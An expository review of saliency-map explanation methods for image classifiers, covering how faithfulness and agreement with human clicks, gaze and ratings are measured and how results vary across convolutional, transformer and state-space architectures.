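# Human perception and saliency explanations: how agreement varies with the explanation method and the model architecture

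## Saliency maps and the measurement of agreement with people

A saliency map is an image-sized grid of scores for how much each location in a picture mattered to a neural network's output. A separate procedure, called the explanation method, computes the map from a trained network and an input image, and different methods compute quite different things. Researchers usually lay the map over the photograph as a heat map and use it to check, for instance, whether a bird classifier responded to the bird or to the branch underneath.

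Some studies compare these maps with where people look or with the regions people need to see to name an object. Others test which maps people find convincing, or whether a map helps them predict what the network will do. Maps and people often disagree, and the disagreement can have three causes. The network may use different evidence from people, the explanation method may misrepresent what the network uses, or the measure may distort the comparison. Researchers cannot distinguish these causes from a single agreement score.

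Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, compared methods on a photograph of a cat and a dog. They computed the evidence for "tiger cat" in VGG, an image-recognition network. Guided backpropagation produced a sharp, detailed image, which barely changed when they computed the evidence for the dog instead. Their own method, Grad-CAM, produced a blurred patch over the cat alone. They also ran Grad-CAM on ResNet-18, a network with a different internal design, and got a different map.

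The right human comparison for these maps depends on the question people are asked. Someone asked to point at the cat would agree with the patch, but someone asked how they can tell that it is a *tiger* cat would probably mention the stripes, which the patch is too coarse to show. Neither answer establishes what VGG or ResNet-18 used.

### Three families of network

A convolutional network slides small learned filters over the image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid that records how strongly the filter's pattern occurs at each position. Later layers apply their own filters to the feature maps of earlier ones, so early layers respond to corners and edges and later ones to things like dog faces. The grids get smaller in later layers, down to 14 by 14 cells in VGG's last convolutional layer.

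A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. In every layer, self-attention combines each token with information from all the others, using weights that the network computes from the tokens themselves. One extra token, which corresponds to no patch, accumulates information from the others and is used for the final classification.

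A state-space model reads the patches as a sequence and carries a running memory from one to the next. With $x_t$ for the current token, $h_t$ for the memory and $y_t$ for the output, each step is

$$h_t=\bar A_t h_{t-1}+\bar B_t x_t,\qquad y_t=C_t^{\top}h_t .$$

In Mamba, the best-known design of this kind, the matrices depend on the current token, so the network can retain information from some patches longer than from others. Vision Mamba scans the image's patches in both directions. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) unrolls the recurrence and finds that each output is a weighted sum of the current and earlier inputs, which makes the recurrence an implicit form of attention.

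These designs affect the maps, at least in how much detail they can hold, because a grid of 14 by 14 cells is coarser than one of 28 by 28.

### How the explanation methods work

The oldest method in common use asks how much the score for a class would change if each pixel changed a little. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from the easy case. If the score $S_c$ for class $c$ were a weighted sum of the pixels, the size of each weight would give the importance of its pixel. A deep network is nothing like a weighted sum, but near a given image $I_0$ a weighted sum approximates it:

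$$S_c(I)\approx w^{\top}I+b,\qquad w=\left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}.$$

The vector $w$ is the input gradient. For a colour image, the saliency map contains the largest absolute value of the gradient over the three colour channels at each pixel, $M_{ij}=\max_k |w_{ijk}|$. Computing the map takes one backward pass through the network, the same kind of computation that training uses.

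The gradient measures sensitivity, which is a different thing from contribution. A feature can matter a great deal and still have a tiny gradient, because the score has already levelled off and a bit more of the feature would add nothing. Integrated gradients is one repair. It starts from a baseline image $\bar x$ that stands for the absence of features, moves in a straight line to the real image $x$, and adds up the gradients on the way:

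$$E(x)=(x-\bar x)\odot\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c(\bar x+\alpha(x-\bar x))}{\partial x}\,d\alpha ,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two grids pixel by pixel.

Raw gradient maps also look terrible: speckle, with the object vaguely visible inside it. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, proposed adding random noise to the image many times and averaging the resulting maps,

$$\hat M_c(x)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}M_c(x+g_i),\qquad g_i\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2).$$

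"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" reports that, judged by eye, noise of 10 to 20 percent of the image's value range worked best and using more than about 50 samples changed little. When an image was changed too slightly for a person to notice, its classification stayed the same but the derivatives at a single pixel varied widely. The paper therefore averages gradients, since a local average should be more meaningful than such an unstable value.

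Smilkov and colleagues acknowledged that the speckle may instead be accurate, because scattered pixels may really be central to the network's decision. They had no ground truth, so they judged the maps by eye, including those for a random sample of 200 images. The evidence for SmoothGrad is therefore mostly that its maps look better. A map's appearance also depends on choices unrelated to the network. They found that a map can come out almost entirely black unless the few most extreme values are capped. They also found that multiplying the map by the image, as some methods do, removes a black ball on a white background from the explanation if black has the value zero.

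Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass. Networks of this period consist largely of ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on and turn negative ones into zero. An ordinary backward pass blocks the signal wherever the unit was inactive on the way forward. Springenberg and colleagues, in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), blocked it also wherever the signal coming back was negative:

$$g_{\text{below}}=\begin{cases}\max(g_{\text{above}},\,0) & \text{if } a>0,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

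where $a$ is the unit's activation on the way forward, $g_{\text{above}}$ is the signal that reaches the unit on the way back, and $g_{\text{below}}$ is the signal that it hands down. If a unit has activation 3 and receives a signal of −2, the ordinary gradient passes −2 down and guided backpropagation passes 0. The pictures come out much cleaner. They are also no longer gradients of anything, as *Striving for Simplicity* acknowledges: the rule yields an "imputed version" of the gradient.

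Grad-CAM works at the last convolutional layer, where the features are most abstract but still have positions. It first gives each feature map $A^k$ a weight, the average gradient of the class score over that map's $Z$ cells, and then adds up the weighted maps and discards whatever is negative:

$$\alpha_k^c=\frac1Z\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k^cA^k\Big).$$

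Suppose one feature map responds to whiskers and has weight 2 for "cat", and another responds to floppy ears and has weight −1. A cell with whisker activation 3 and ear activation 1 scores 5. A cell with no whisker activation and ear activation 4 scores −4, which the last step sets to zero. Stretching the small grid to the size of the photograph gives a blurry heatmap. Selvaraju and colleagues also multiplied this heatmap by a guided backpropagation map, to show fine detail only on the right object, and called the product Guided Grad-CAM.

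Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM keep the weighted sum of feature maps but compute the weights without gradients. Ablation-CAM switches off one feature map at a time and uses the relative fall in the score as that map's weight, $\alpha_k^c=(S_c-S_c^{\setminus k})/S_c$. Score-CAM masks the input image with each feature map, runs the network on the masked image, and uses the resulting score to weight the map. Both methods need one extra run of the network per feature map.

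Occlusion needs no access to the network's insides at all. Zeiler and Fergus, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), slid a grey square across the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In the score notation used so far, the importance of a region $U$ is the drop

$$O(U)=S_c(x)-S_c(x_{\setminus U}),$$

where $x_{\setminus U}$ is the image with $U$ covered. In one photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face made the probability of "Pomeranian" fall sharply, and the network's top guess became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the single strongest feature in the last convolutional layer responded to lettering on the bodywork, while the classifier's output depended most on the wheel. So even within one network, the strongest response and the decisive evidence can sit in different places. Occlusion is slow,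 because every position of the square requires a new run. Selvaraju and colleagues found Grad-CAM's maps very similar to occlusion maps at a small fraction of the cost.

LIME, which *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced for any classifier and any kind of data, covers many regions at once and fits a simple model to the outcomes. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) divides the image version into three steps. A segmentation algorithm first cuts the picture into superpixels, patches of similar neighbouring pixels. LIME then creates perturbed copies in which a random selection of superpixels is missing, and runs the classifier $f$ on each. Finally it fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from the list $z^{(i)}$ of ones and zeros that records which superpixels were present in copy $x^{(i)}$:

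$$\min_{w,b}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}\pi_i\left(f(x^{(i)})-b-w^{\top}z^{(i)}\right)^2 .$$

The factor $\pi_i$ gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. Each fitted weight in $w$ becomes the score of a whole superpixel. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) used the default settings of 50 superpixels and 1,000 copies, out of $2^{50}$ possible selections. It also pointed out a weakness LIME shares with occlusion: photographs with grey holes are unlike the network's training images, so the holes themselves may cause part of the measured drop. The outlines in a LIME map come from the segmentation algorithm, which follows visible borders regardless of what the network does. This complicates comparisons with people, because people like explanations that follow visible borders.

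Relevance propagation treats the class score as a quantity to share out. Starting at the output, each layer hands its relevance down to the layer below in proportion to what each unit contributed, so that the total stays the same all the way to the pixels. With $a_j$ for the activation of a unit, $w_{jk}$ for its connection to unit $k$ above, and $z_{jk}=a_jw_{jk}$, a common version of the rule is

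$$R_j=\sum_k\frac{z_{jk}}{\sum_{j'}z_{j'k}+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\sum_{j'}z_{j'k}\big)}\,R_k .$$

The small number $\epsilon$ keeps the fraction from becoming very large when the contributions nearly cancel, but it also removes a little relevance at every layer.

Transformers offer an apparently easier route, since they compute attention weights anyway. Attention rollout takes the table of attention weights in each layer, adds a term for the shortcut connections that carry every token forward unchanged, and multiplies the tables together. The row that belongs to the classification token then shows how much of each patch could have reached it. Rollout ignores the class, though, so the cat and the dog get the same map, and it does not separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. A later method that Stefani and colleagues call ViTLRP corrects both faults by weighting the attention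 table $A^{(b)}$ of each layer $b$ with its relevance $R^{(b)}$ and with the gradient of the class score:

$$\bar A^{(b)}=I+\mathbb E_h\big(\nabla A^{(b)}\odot R^{(b)}\big)^{+},\qquad C=\bar A^{(1)}\bar A^{(2)}\cdots\bar A^{(B)} .$$

Here $\mathbb E_h$ averages over the parallel attention units within a layer, the plus sign drops negative values, $I$ stands for the shortcut connections and $B$ is the number of layers. Mamba needs its own adjustment because it contains gates that multiply one signal by another. The straightforward rule would credit both signals in full, doubling the relevance at every gate. MambaLRP gives all the relevance to the gated signal and none to the gate.

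These methods all produce a grid of numbers over an image, called a saliency map, but the numbers measure different things. A gradient map shows how sensitive the model's score is to small changes in each pixel, an occlusion map shows how the score changes when parts of the image are removed, and a relevance map divides the score among the pixels. There is no reason to expect the maps to match, even when each method works perfectly.

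### Plausibility and faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility from faithfulness, which the literature had tended to treat as one. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. They wrote about language models, but the same distinction applies to images.

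Guided backpropagation is the standard example of a method that produces plausible but unfaithful maps. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) took trained networks, including the convolutional network Inception v3, and replaced the learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output downwards. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, as they should when a network loses what it has learned. Maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not change on any network or dataset in the study, so they cannot explain what the networks had learned. Adebayo and colleagues also found that these maps looked strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that uses no training and no network.

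In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to memorise the shuffled labels. For a handwritten zero, guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as positive evidence. The map seems sensible at a glance, although a network trained on shuffled labels could not learn what distinguishes a zero from other digits.

Conversely, a saliency map can agree with people even when the network uses different evidence from them. *Crowdsourcing Evaluation of Saliency-based XAI Methods* (Lu, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2021) notes that photographs of aeroplanes usually have sky in the background, so a classifier can do well by recognising sky. A faithful map for such a classifier would highlight the sky and not the aeroplane, and most people would call it a bad explanation. Guided backpropagation on the same classifier would very likely highlight the aeroplane,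 because that is where the edges are, and people would approve. The map would agree with them only because the method misrepresents the evidence the classifier uses.

For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg want to keep human judgement out of the evaluation of faithfulness. People cannot tell whether an explanation matches the model's workings, because if they already understood the model, they would not need the explanation. Comparing maps with human annotations does not measure faithfulness either, since annotations express what people think the model *should* use. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) accordingly lists comparing explanations with human highlights and asking people directly as the usual ways to measure plausibility.

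Better human performance with an explanation also doesn't show that the explanation is faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlighting would never reflect how the model reached its answer.

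Researchers mostly measure faithfulness by deletion. They erase the regions that the map ranks highest and check whether the prediction changes, or keep only those regions and check whether the prediction stays the same. These tests assume that the parts of an image contribute independently, and they share occlusion's problem of leaving unnatural holes in the image. The situation has not improved much since 2020. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as something that can be assessed only through proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can give different results across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg expected no method to be faithful everywhere and called for degrees of faithfulness on particular models, tasks and kinds of input. That seems right for saliency maps too. The randomisation test is a low bar, and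 passing it shows only that Grad-CAM depends on the network in some way.

### Levels of evaluation and kinds of human data

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sort evaluations by how much of the real situation they preserve. In application-grounded evaluation, real users perform the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses with the system's help. Human-grounded evaluation also uses people but simplifies the task so that ordinary volunteers can do it. Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people and instead computes a proxy for quality, such as how few features an explanation uses or how well it performs on a deletion test.

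Human-grounded evaluation is therefore a middle option, cheaper than a hospital trial and a more direct measure of human understanding than a formula. Doshi-Velez and Kim give three examples. In a binary forced choice, people see two explanations and pick the better one. In forward simulation, they see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and say what would have to change for the model to give a different one. The forced choice measures plausibility almost by definition. The simulation tasks are more demanding, because a plausible map that is unrelated to the network should not help people predict its behavior, at least if the experiment prevents them from predicting it by other means.

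Most comparisons between maps and people belong on this middle level, though some are also partly functional. When researchers record human data once and then score thousands of maps against it, the scoring involves no people and works like a functional proxy. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought proxies most appropriate where experiments with people had already validated them. The later evidence on validation is discouraging. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps and concluded that automated scores typically diverge from what happens when people work with the maps. This held both for scores of fidelity to the network and for scores of similarity to regions that people had selected.

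The human side of the comparison comes in several forms, and they record different things:

- Clicks. People mark or uncover the regions they consider important for recognising the object. Pooled over many people, the marks form a human importance map. It reflects deliberate choice, including people's theories about what ought to matter.
- Gaze. An eye tracker records where people's eyes rest while they look at the image, and smoothing those points gives a fixation map. Eyes go to the informative places, but also to faces, to the middle of the screen and to whatever the instructions made relevant.
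- Guesses. People see only the part of an image that a map ranks highest and try to name the object. The score is their exposure at the first correct answer, meaning how much of the image they had seen by then. Some studies collect such guesses through a game with a purpose, a game whose ordinary play yields research data.
- Ratings. People say how good, clear or convincing a map looks, on a scale or by choosing between maps.
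- Predictions. People use maps to anticipate the network's output or its mistakes.

Clicks and gaze yield a second grid, which researchers can compare with the saliency map cell by cell. Guesses, ratings and predictions yield a single score for the whole map. A method can do well on one measure and badly on another. Lu and colleagues' sky map would fail a guessing test, because people can't identify an aeroplane from a patch of blue, but it might work very well for predicting that the classifier will mistake a kite for an aeroplane.

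### Measures of agreement between two maps

Let $P$ be the saliency map and $Q$ the human map, both with $m$ cells. Pearson correlation asks whether cells above the average in one map are above the average in the other, in proportion:

$$r=\frac{\sum_u (P_u-\bar P)(Q_u-\bar Q)}{\sqrt{\sum_u (P_u-\bar P)^2\;\sum_u (Q_u-\bar Q)^2}} .$$

The Pearson correlation $r$ runs from −1 to 1. Adding a constant to a map or multiplying it by a positive number leaves $r$ unchanged, so $r$ does not depend on the map's overall brightness or contrast. A few very bright cells can dominate its value.

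Spearman correlation replaces each value with its rank and computes the Pearson correlation of the ranks. It measures only how similarly the two maps order the cells, which limits the effect of extreme values. This suits saliency maps, whose scores have no natural unit. However, it gives the order of the unimportant cells as much weight as the order of the important ones, and a Grad-CAM map, with its negative values set to zero, can have large areas of tied cells with no order.

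Jensen-Shannon similarity treats each map as a probability distribution. After rescaling both so that their cells sum to 1, it compares each with their average $M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$:

$$\mathrm{JSS}=1-\tfrac12\sum_u P_u\log_2\frac{P_u}{M_u}-\tfrac12\sum_u Q_u\log_2\frac{Q_u}{M_u} .$$

The result is 1 for identical maps and 0 for maps that share no cell. Chi-square similarity, $1-\sum_u (P_u-Q_u)^2/(P_u+Q_u)$, uses the same rescaled maps and ranges from −1 to 1. Both measure how much of the total weight lies in the same cells. Matching peaks affect the scores only through this overlap.

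A toy image with four cells shows how much this matters. People put the most weight on the first cell and the least on the last. Map A ranks the cells in the same order but exaggerates the differences between them. Map B gives the cells almost equal weight, rising slightly from the first to the last.

| Map | Cells | Jensen-Shannon | Chi-square | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | | | | |
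| A | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.24, 0.25, 0.25, 0.26 | 0.96 | 0.88 | −0.95 | −0.95 |

B scores higher than A on Jensen-Shannon similarity, but A's Pearson correlation is close to 1 and B's is close to −1. B clearly disagrees with the people, since it ranks their favourite cell last. It still scores higher on similarity because a flat map is never far from a gently sloping one, whereas A puts too much weight on the first cell. A completely flat map, with 0.25 in every cell, would also have a similarity of 0.96 despite containing no information. Its Pearson correlation would be undefined because its values don't vary.

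How the maps are prepared matters as much as the formula used to compare them. Stefani and colleagues first stretch every map so that its lowest cell becomes 0 and its highest 1, then rescale it to sum to 1. Doing this to the four cells turns B into (0, 0.25, 0.25, 0.5) and the human map into roughly (0.5, 0.33, 0.17, 0). B's Jensen-Shannon similarity drops from 0.96 to 0.49 and A's rises to 0.97, so A ranks above B again. Pearson correlation does not change. Stretching does not solve the problem for real images, where one extreme pixel can set the scale for all the rest. In the same team's comparison with human gaze, one set of chest X-ray maps reached a Jensen-Shannon similarity of 0.82 with a Pearson correlation of −0.01.

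The treatment of positive and negative values can also change how well saliency maps appear to agree. When Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of Inception v3, the integrated-gradients maps kept a high Spearman correlation with the originals if absolute values were compared. With the signs left in, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The two comparisons differed only in whether they treated a pixel that counts against a class the same as one that counts for it. Human maps of clicks or gaze contain no negative values, so every study that compares them with a signed method has to decide how to handle the method's negative values.

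Even with a well-chosen measure, an agreement score is hard to interpret without knowing how much people agree with each other. People differ, so no map can match all of them. To estimate the human ceiling, researchers divide the participants into separate groups, build a map from each, and compute the agreement between the groups with the same measure. If two groups correlate at 0.6 on a set of images, a network at 0.54 reaches 90% of the ceiling, and a network at 0.3 reaches half of it. This method needs at least two participants, and with only a few, the group maps are noisy and the ceiling comes out too low, which makes the network look better than it is.

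The centre-bias baseline is at the other end. Photographers put their subject near the middle of the frame, and viewers tend to look there first. A single map that is bright in the centre and dark at the edges will therefore match human data fairly well when used for every image, although it contains no information about any of them. Grad-CAM also tends to produce a soft central blob for a photograph with one large object in the middle. If a method's maps correlate with gaze at 0.5 and the fixed map reaches only 0.2, the method's score reflects something in the individual images, but if the fixed map also reaches 0.5, the score is no evidence of agreement beyond a shared bias towards the centre.

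## Comparing saliency maps across architectures

If two networks have very different saliency maps for the same image, people can agree with at most one of the maps. Researchers can measure this difference without human judges by using the same explanation method on each network.

### Chest X-rays and image authenticity

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging*, made an early comparison of saliency maps across models that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. They compared two independently trained copies of InceptionV3, and also compared InceptionV3 with DenseNet121, another convolutional network. They used five methods: the gradient, SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad applied to integrated gradients, Grad-CAM, and XRAI, which scores whole regions instead of single pixels. Even the two InceptionV3 copies gave considerably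 different maps with every method. Between InceptionV3 and DenseNet121, the two SmoothGrad variants gave the least similar maps by Spearman correlation, and Grad-CAM gave the most similar. Arun and colleagues called Grad-CAM "highly agnostic to model architecture".

One pair of convolutional networks and one kind of image are limited evidence for that conclusion. Similar Grad-CAM maps could mean that both networks rely on the same part of the lung, or that Grad-CAM maps are too blurry to differ much. Two blurry patches over the same chest overlap easily, while two speckled maps correlate only if the speckles coincide. The Grad-CAM maps did at least depend on the weights, since they deteriorated greatly when Arun and colleagues replaced InceptionV3's weights with random numbers.

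The plain gradient's maps did not deteriorate much, which conflicts with what Adebayo and colleagues found on photographs. The measure may explain part of the difference. Arun and colleagues also scored maps by their overlap with boxes that experts had drawn around the pneumonia, and if a map barely overlaps with the box at the start, its score cannot fall much.

Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, compared more networks on predicting human judgements. The judgements were 25 people's ratings of how real 1,367 AI-generated pictures looked. Five of the six networks were ordinary pretrained image classifiers. The sixth, Barlow Twins, was a ResNet trained without labels to produce similar outputs for two altered versions of the same image. They froze each network and trained a small regression head on top to predict the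 average rating from the network's features. They trained ten heads per network, each with a different random start and data split.

| Network | Correlation with human ratings | The same, with image quality removed | Grad-CAM agreement between the ten variants | LIME agreement between the ten variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Barlow Twins | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
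| VGG19 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| VGG16 | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| ResNet152 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.76 |

The last two columns give the average correlation between the maps that two variants of the same network produced for the same image. Agreement between different networks was much lower. For Grad-CAM, it averaged low to moderate but varied widely from image to image, and the maps from the two VGG networks were noticeably different from those of the other four. For pixel masking, a form of occlusion that centres squares of 3, 17 and 65 pixels on every pixel in turn, the correlations were near zero except between VGG16 and VGG19, where the correlation was 0.35.

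The near-zero figures are hard to interpret because Re Depaolini and Hasson did not run pixel masking on several variants of the same network, which would have taken around two hours per image. Without that baseline, nobody knows whether two variants of ResNet152 would have agreed any better than different networks did. The LIME results are stronger evidence, because variants of one network agreed at 0.76 to 0.88 while different networks agreed only weakly. LIME used the same superpixels for every network, so mismatched outlines can't explain the disagreement. However, LIME's linear model fit these networks only moderately well, and the study used Pearson correlation within networks but Spearman correlation between them.

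All ten variants of ResNet152 share the same frozen features, so their high agreement, a correlation of 0.99, means that ten small heads use those features in much the same way. Training the whole of ResNet152 ten times would probably give a lower correlation, since Arun and colleagues saw considerable differences between two copies of InceptionV3. Moving from ResNet152 to VGG16 changes both the architecture and the pretraining run, and moving to Barlow Twins also changes the training objective. The gap between agreement within networks and agreement across networks therefore does not measure the effect of architecture alone.

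Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, report a similar gap for ordinary photographs. The Grad-CAM maps of ResNet-50 and VGG-16 had a mean absolute difference of 0.193. Fine-tuning the networks on images with missing patches changed their maps by only 0.047 and 0.039. But a fine-tuned copy starts from the original's weights, so this baseline also makes the gap between architectures look larger.

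### Equal prediction and different explanations

Re Depaolini and Hasson draw a conclusion that holds up despite these problems. Suppose two networks predict people's authenticity ratings equally well, but one network's map highlights the hands in a picture and the other's highlights the background. The ratings give no reason to prefer one map over the other, so we cannot infer from the first map that people judge authenticity by the hands. This is called "non-identifiability", which means that the data are compatible with several explanations and do not determine which is correct.

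The VGG networks show how this can happen. People's ratings of authenticity and image quality correlated at 0.84 in this dataset, so a network can predict authenticity fairly well by responding to quality. After the analysis removed the part of the authenticity ratings explained by quality, the VGG networks predicted almost none of what remained. EfficientNetB3 had a slightly lower overall correlation than VGG16, but its predictions still correlated at 0.20 with the remainder. In this case the maps may well differ because the networks use different evidence.

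Models with the same architecture can make similar predictions but produce different saliency maps. The predictions of the ten DenseNet161 variants correlated at 0.90, but the most important 5 percent of pixels in their Grad-CAM maps had an average overlap (shared area divided by combined area) of only 0.41.

Re Depaolini and Hasson do not conclude that all the maps are wrong. One network's map might be right, or each map might show part of the evidence that people use. Averaging the predictions of all 60 variants raised the correlation with human ratings to 0.73, which fits the second possibility. Testing which possibility is correct requires independent human data. Such data are hard to get for authenticity, because asking people to mark the "authentic" regions of a picture assumes that authenticity is located in particular regions.

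### How architecture changes a map

The simplest reason saliency maps differ across architectures is resolution. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) applied thirteen explanation methods to eight pretrained networks: ResNet-50, the standard vision transformer ViT-B/16, and six newer transformers and hybrids. Several of the newer ones, such as Swin-B, end in a 7 by 7 grid. Grad-CAM enlarges that grid 32-fold in each direction to cover a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which leaves visible square blocks. VGG's 14 by 14 grid has 196 values, compared with 49 in a 7 by 7 grid. Two networks could rely on the same bird's beak and still produce different maps, because a beak that fills one cell of the finer grid fills only a quarter of a cell in the coarser one.

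Coarse maps also do well on lenient tests. Swin-B's Grad-CAM map had its brightest point inside the box around the object in every image, but only 51 percent of the map's total weight fell inside the object's outline, compared with 18 percent for a random map.

Where to compute the map is less obvious in a transformer. ViT-B/16 keeps a 14 by 14 grid of patch tokens through every layer, but its classifier uses only the extra classification token. After the last layer, the patch tokens no longer influence the score, so their gradients are zero and Grad-CAM would produce an empty map. The usual solution is to compute the map at the input of the last block, where the patch tokens still feed into the classification token. "The last layer" therefore means something different for ViT-B/16 than for ResNet-50.

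These settings can change the result of a comparison. Nishankar and colleagues measured how much Grad-CAM maps change when the image changes slightly. Lower scores mean more stable maps. With one software implementation, the scores were 0.27 for ResNet-50 and 1.94 for ViT-B/16. With a second implementation, on a smaller set of images, they were 0.32 and 0.27. The first implementation alone would suggest that Grad-CAM is far less stable on the transformer.

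Grad-CAM also relies on each cell in the late grid representing its own part of the image. Self-attention weakens that link because every token collects information from all the others. The worst failure in the benchmark involved EfficientViT, which uses linear attention, a variant that needs less computation than standard attention. On the larger version of EfficientViT, Grad-CAM's brightest point fell inside the object's box in only 55 percent of images, compared with 61 percent for a randomly chosen point. Nishankar and colleagues suggest that linear attention flattens the features by spreading information over the whole grid. They found flatter features in EfficientViT than in Swin-B, but they compared them over only 20 images.

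Those Grad-CAM maps give the false impression that EfficientViT classifies objects by their background. The network evidently responds to the object itself, because the brightest point of the map fell inside the box in 88 percent of images with occlusion and 92 percent with SmoothGrad.

Some large transformers have a related problem with high-norm tokens. A few tokens over plain background have much larger norms than the rest and store information about the whole image instead of their own patch. A map built from attention weights or token values can then highlight an empty piece of sky. The map is correct in that the network does use that token, but the token's information did not come from the sky. Nishankar and colleagues did not test how much this contributes to their results.

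Gradient maps have full resolution, but the architecture adds its own pattern to them. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives an example in which a two-by-two filter, with three weights of 1 and one of −1, moves across an image in steps of two pixels (a stride of 2). Each pixel is therefore multiplied by exactly one weight. If the output is the sum of all the filter's results, the gradient at each pixel equals that weight, which is −1 at every second pixel of every second row and 1 everywhere else. This pattern would be the same for any image.

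Max-pooling, which shrinks a grid by keeping only the largest value in each small block, adds a similar pattern. If a block contains the values 5, 3, 2 and 1 and receives a gradient of 8 in the backward pass, max-pooling passes all 8 to the cell containing 5 and nothing to the others. Average-pooling would pass 2 to each cell. After several rounds of max-pooling, the gradient consists of scattered spikes.

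In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) traced this noise through ResNet50 and VGG16 and found that fine-grained variation in the gradient jumped at each max-pooling step. The same jumps appeared in untrained networks, so training does not cause them. Replacing max-pooling with average-pooling reduced them.

They then filtered out detail finer than a cut-off, which they chose for each network and method to get the best score on a deletion and insertion test. Filtering raised SmoothGrad's score from 0.23 to 0.37 on ResNet50 and from 0.11 to 0.17 on a vision transformer, which has no max-pooling. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) uses the same filter and also gives pooling as the probable cause. The best cut-off differed even between ResNets, so smoothing every network's maps by the same amount will favour some networks over others.

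The filter improves faithfulness more on some tests than on others. A second faithfulness measure barely changed, but Muzellec and colleagues found that this measure favours fine-grained maps even when they are random. The filtered gradient predicted the network's response to small image changes almost as well as the original gradient did, which is better evidence that the discarded detail is noise.

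Gradients can also be noisy because the score itself is uneven. Suppose that the score contains a small ripple, $\sin(\omega t)$, as some pixel value $t$ changes. Its derivative is $\omega\cos(\omega t)$, so a ripple that is ten times as fast counts ten times as much in the gradient, even if it hardly affects the score. Averaging over random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, as SmoothGrad does, shrinks the ripple again, and the two effects multiply:

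$$\text{weight of a ripple}=\omega\,e^{-\sigma^2\omega^2/2}.$$

This weight is largest at $\omega=1/\sigma$, so the noise level determines which ripples dominate the map. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) proves more generally that gradients amplify fast variation and perturbations dampen it. If InceptionV3 and DenseNet121 have different ripples, the same noise level will weight them differently. That might be one reason their SmoothGrad maps disagreed so much, but Arun and colleagues did not test it.

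### Some architectures are harder to explain

A method can also be less accurate on one network than on another. To compare networks fairly, Hesse and colleagues first fine-tuned each one on images with a missing patch, so that such images would be familiar. They then divided every test image into 16 patches, deleted one patch at a time and recorded the drop in the class score. A map scores well if ranking the patches by their total saliency gives the same order as ranking them by the drop in class score.

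Maps of VGG-16 were the most accurate by this test, followed by those of ResNet-50 and then ViT-B/16. Among ResNets, accuracy fell as depth increased from 18 to 152 layers. Even on ResNet-50, the best general-purpose method reached a rank correlation of only 0.25. If the maps of ViT-B/16 match people less well than those of VGG-16, the transformer may be less humanlike, or its maps may be less accurate. The test is also biased because it deletes only one patch at a time, and a network that can recognise a dog from either its head or its legs loses little when one of them is deleted.

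Hesse and colleagues found that the ranking of methods stayed fairly stable across these three networks. But when Nishankar and colleagues ranked methods by how often the brightest point fell inside the object's box, the rankings for two networks correlated at only 0.35 on average. The results differ partly because Nishankar and colleagues measured how well a method locates the object, while Hesse and colleagues measured how well it predicts the effect of deleting patches. The choice of networks also matters. The lowest correlation that Nishankar and colleagues single out, 0.17, is between ResNet-50 and the larger EfficientViT, and Hesse and colleagues tested nothing like EfficientViT.

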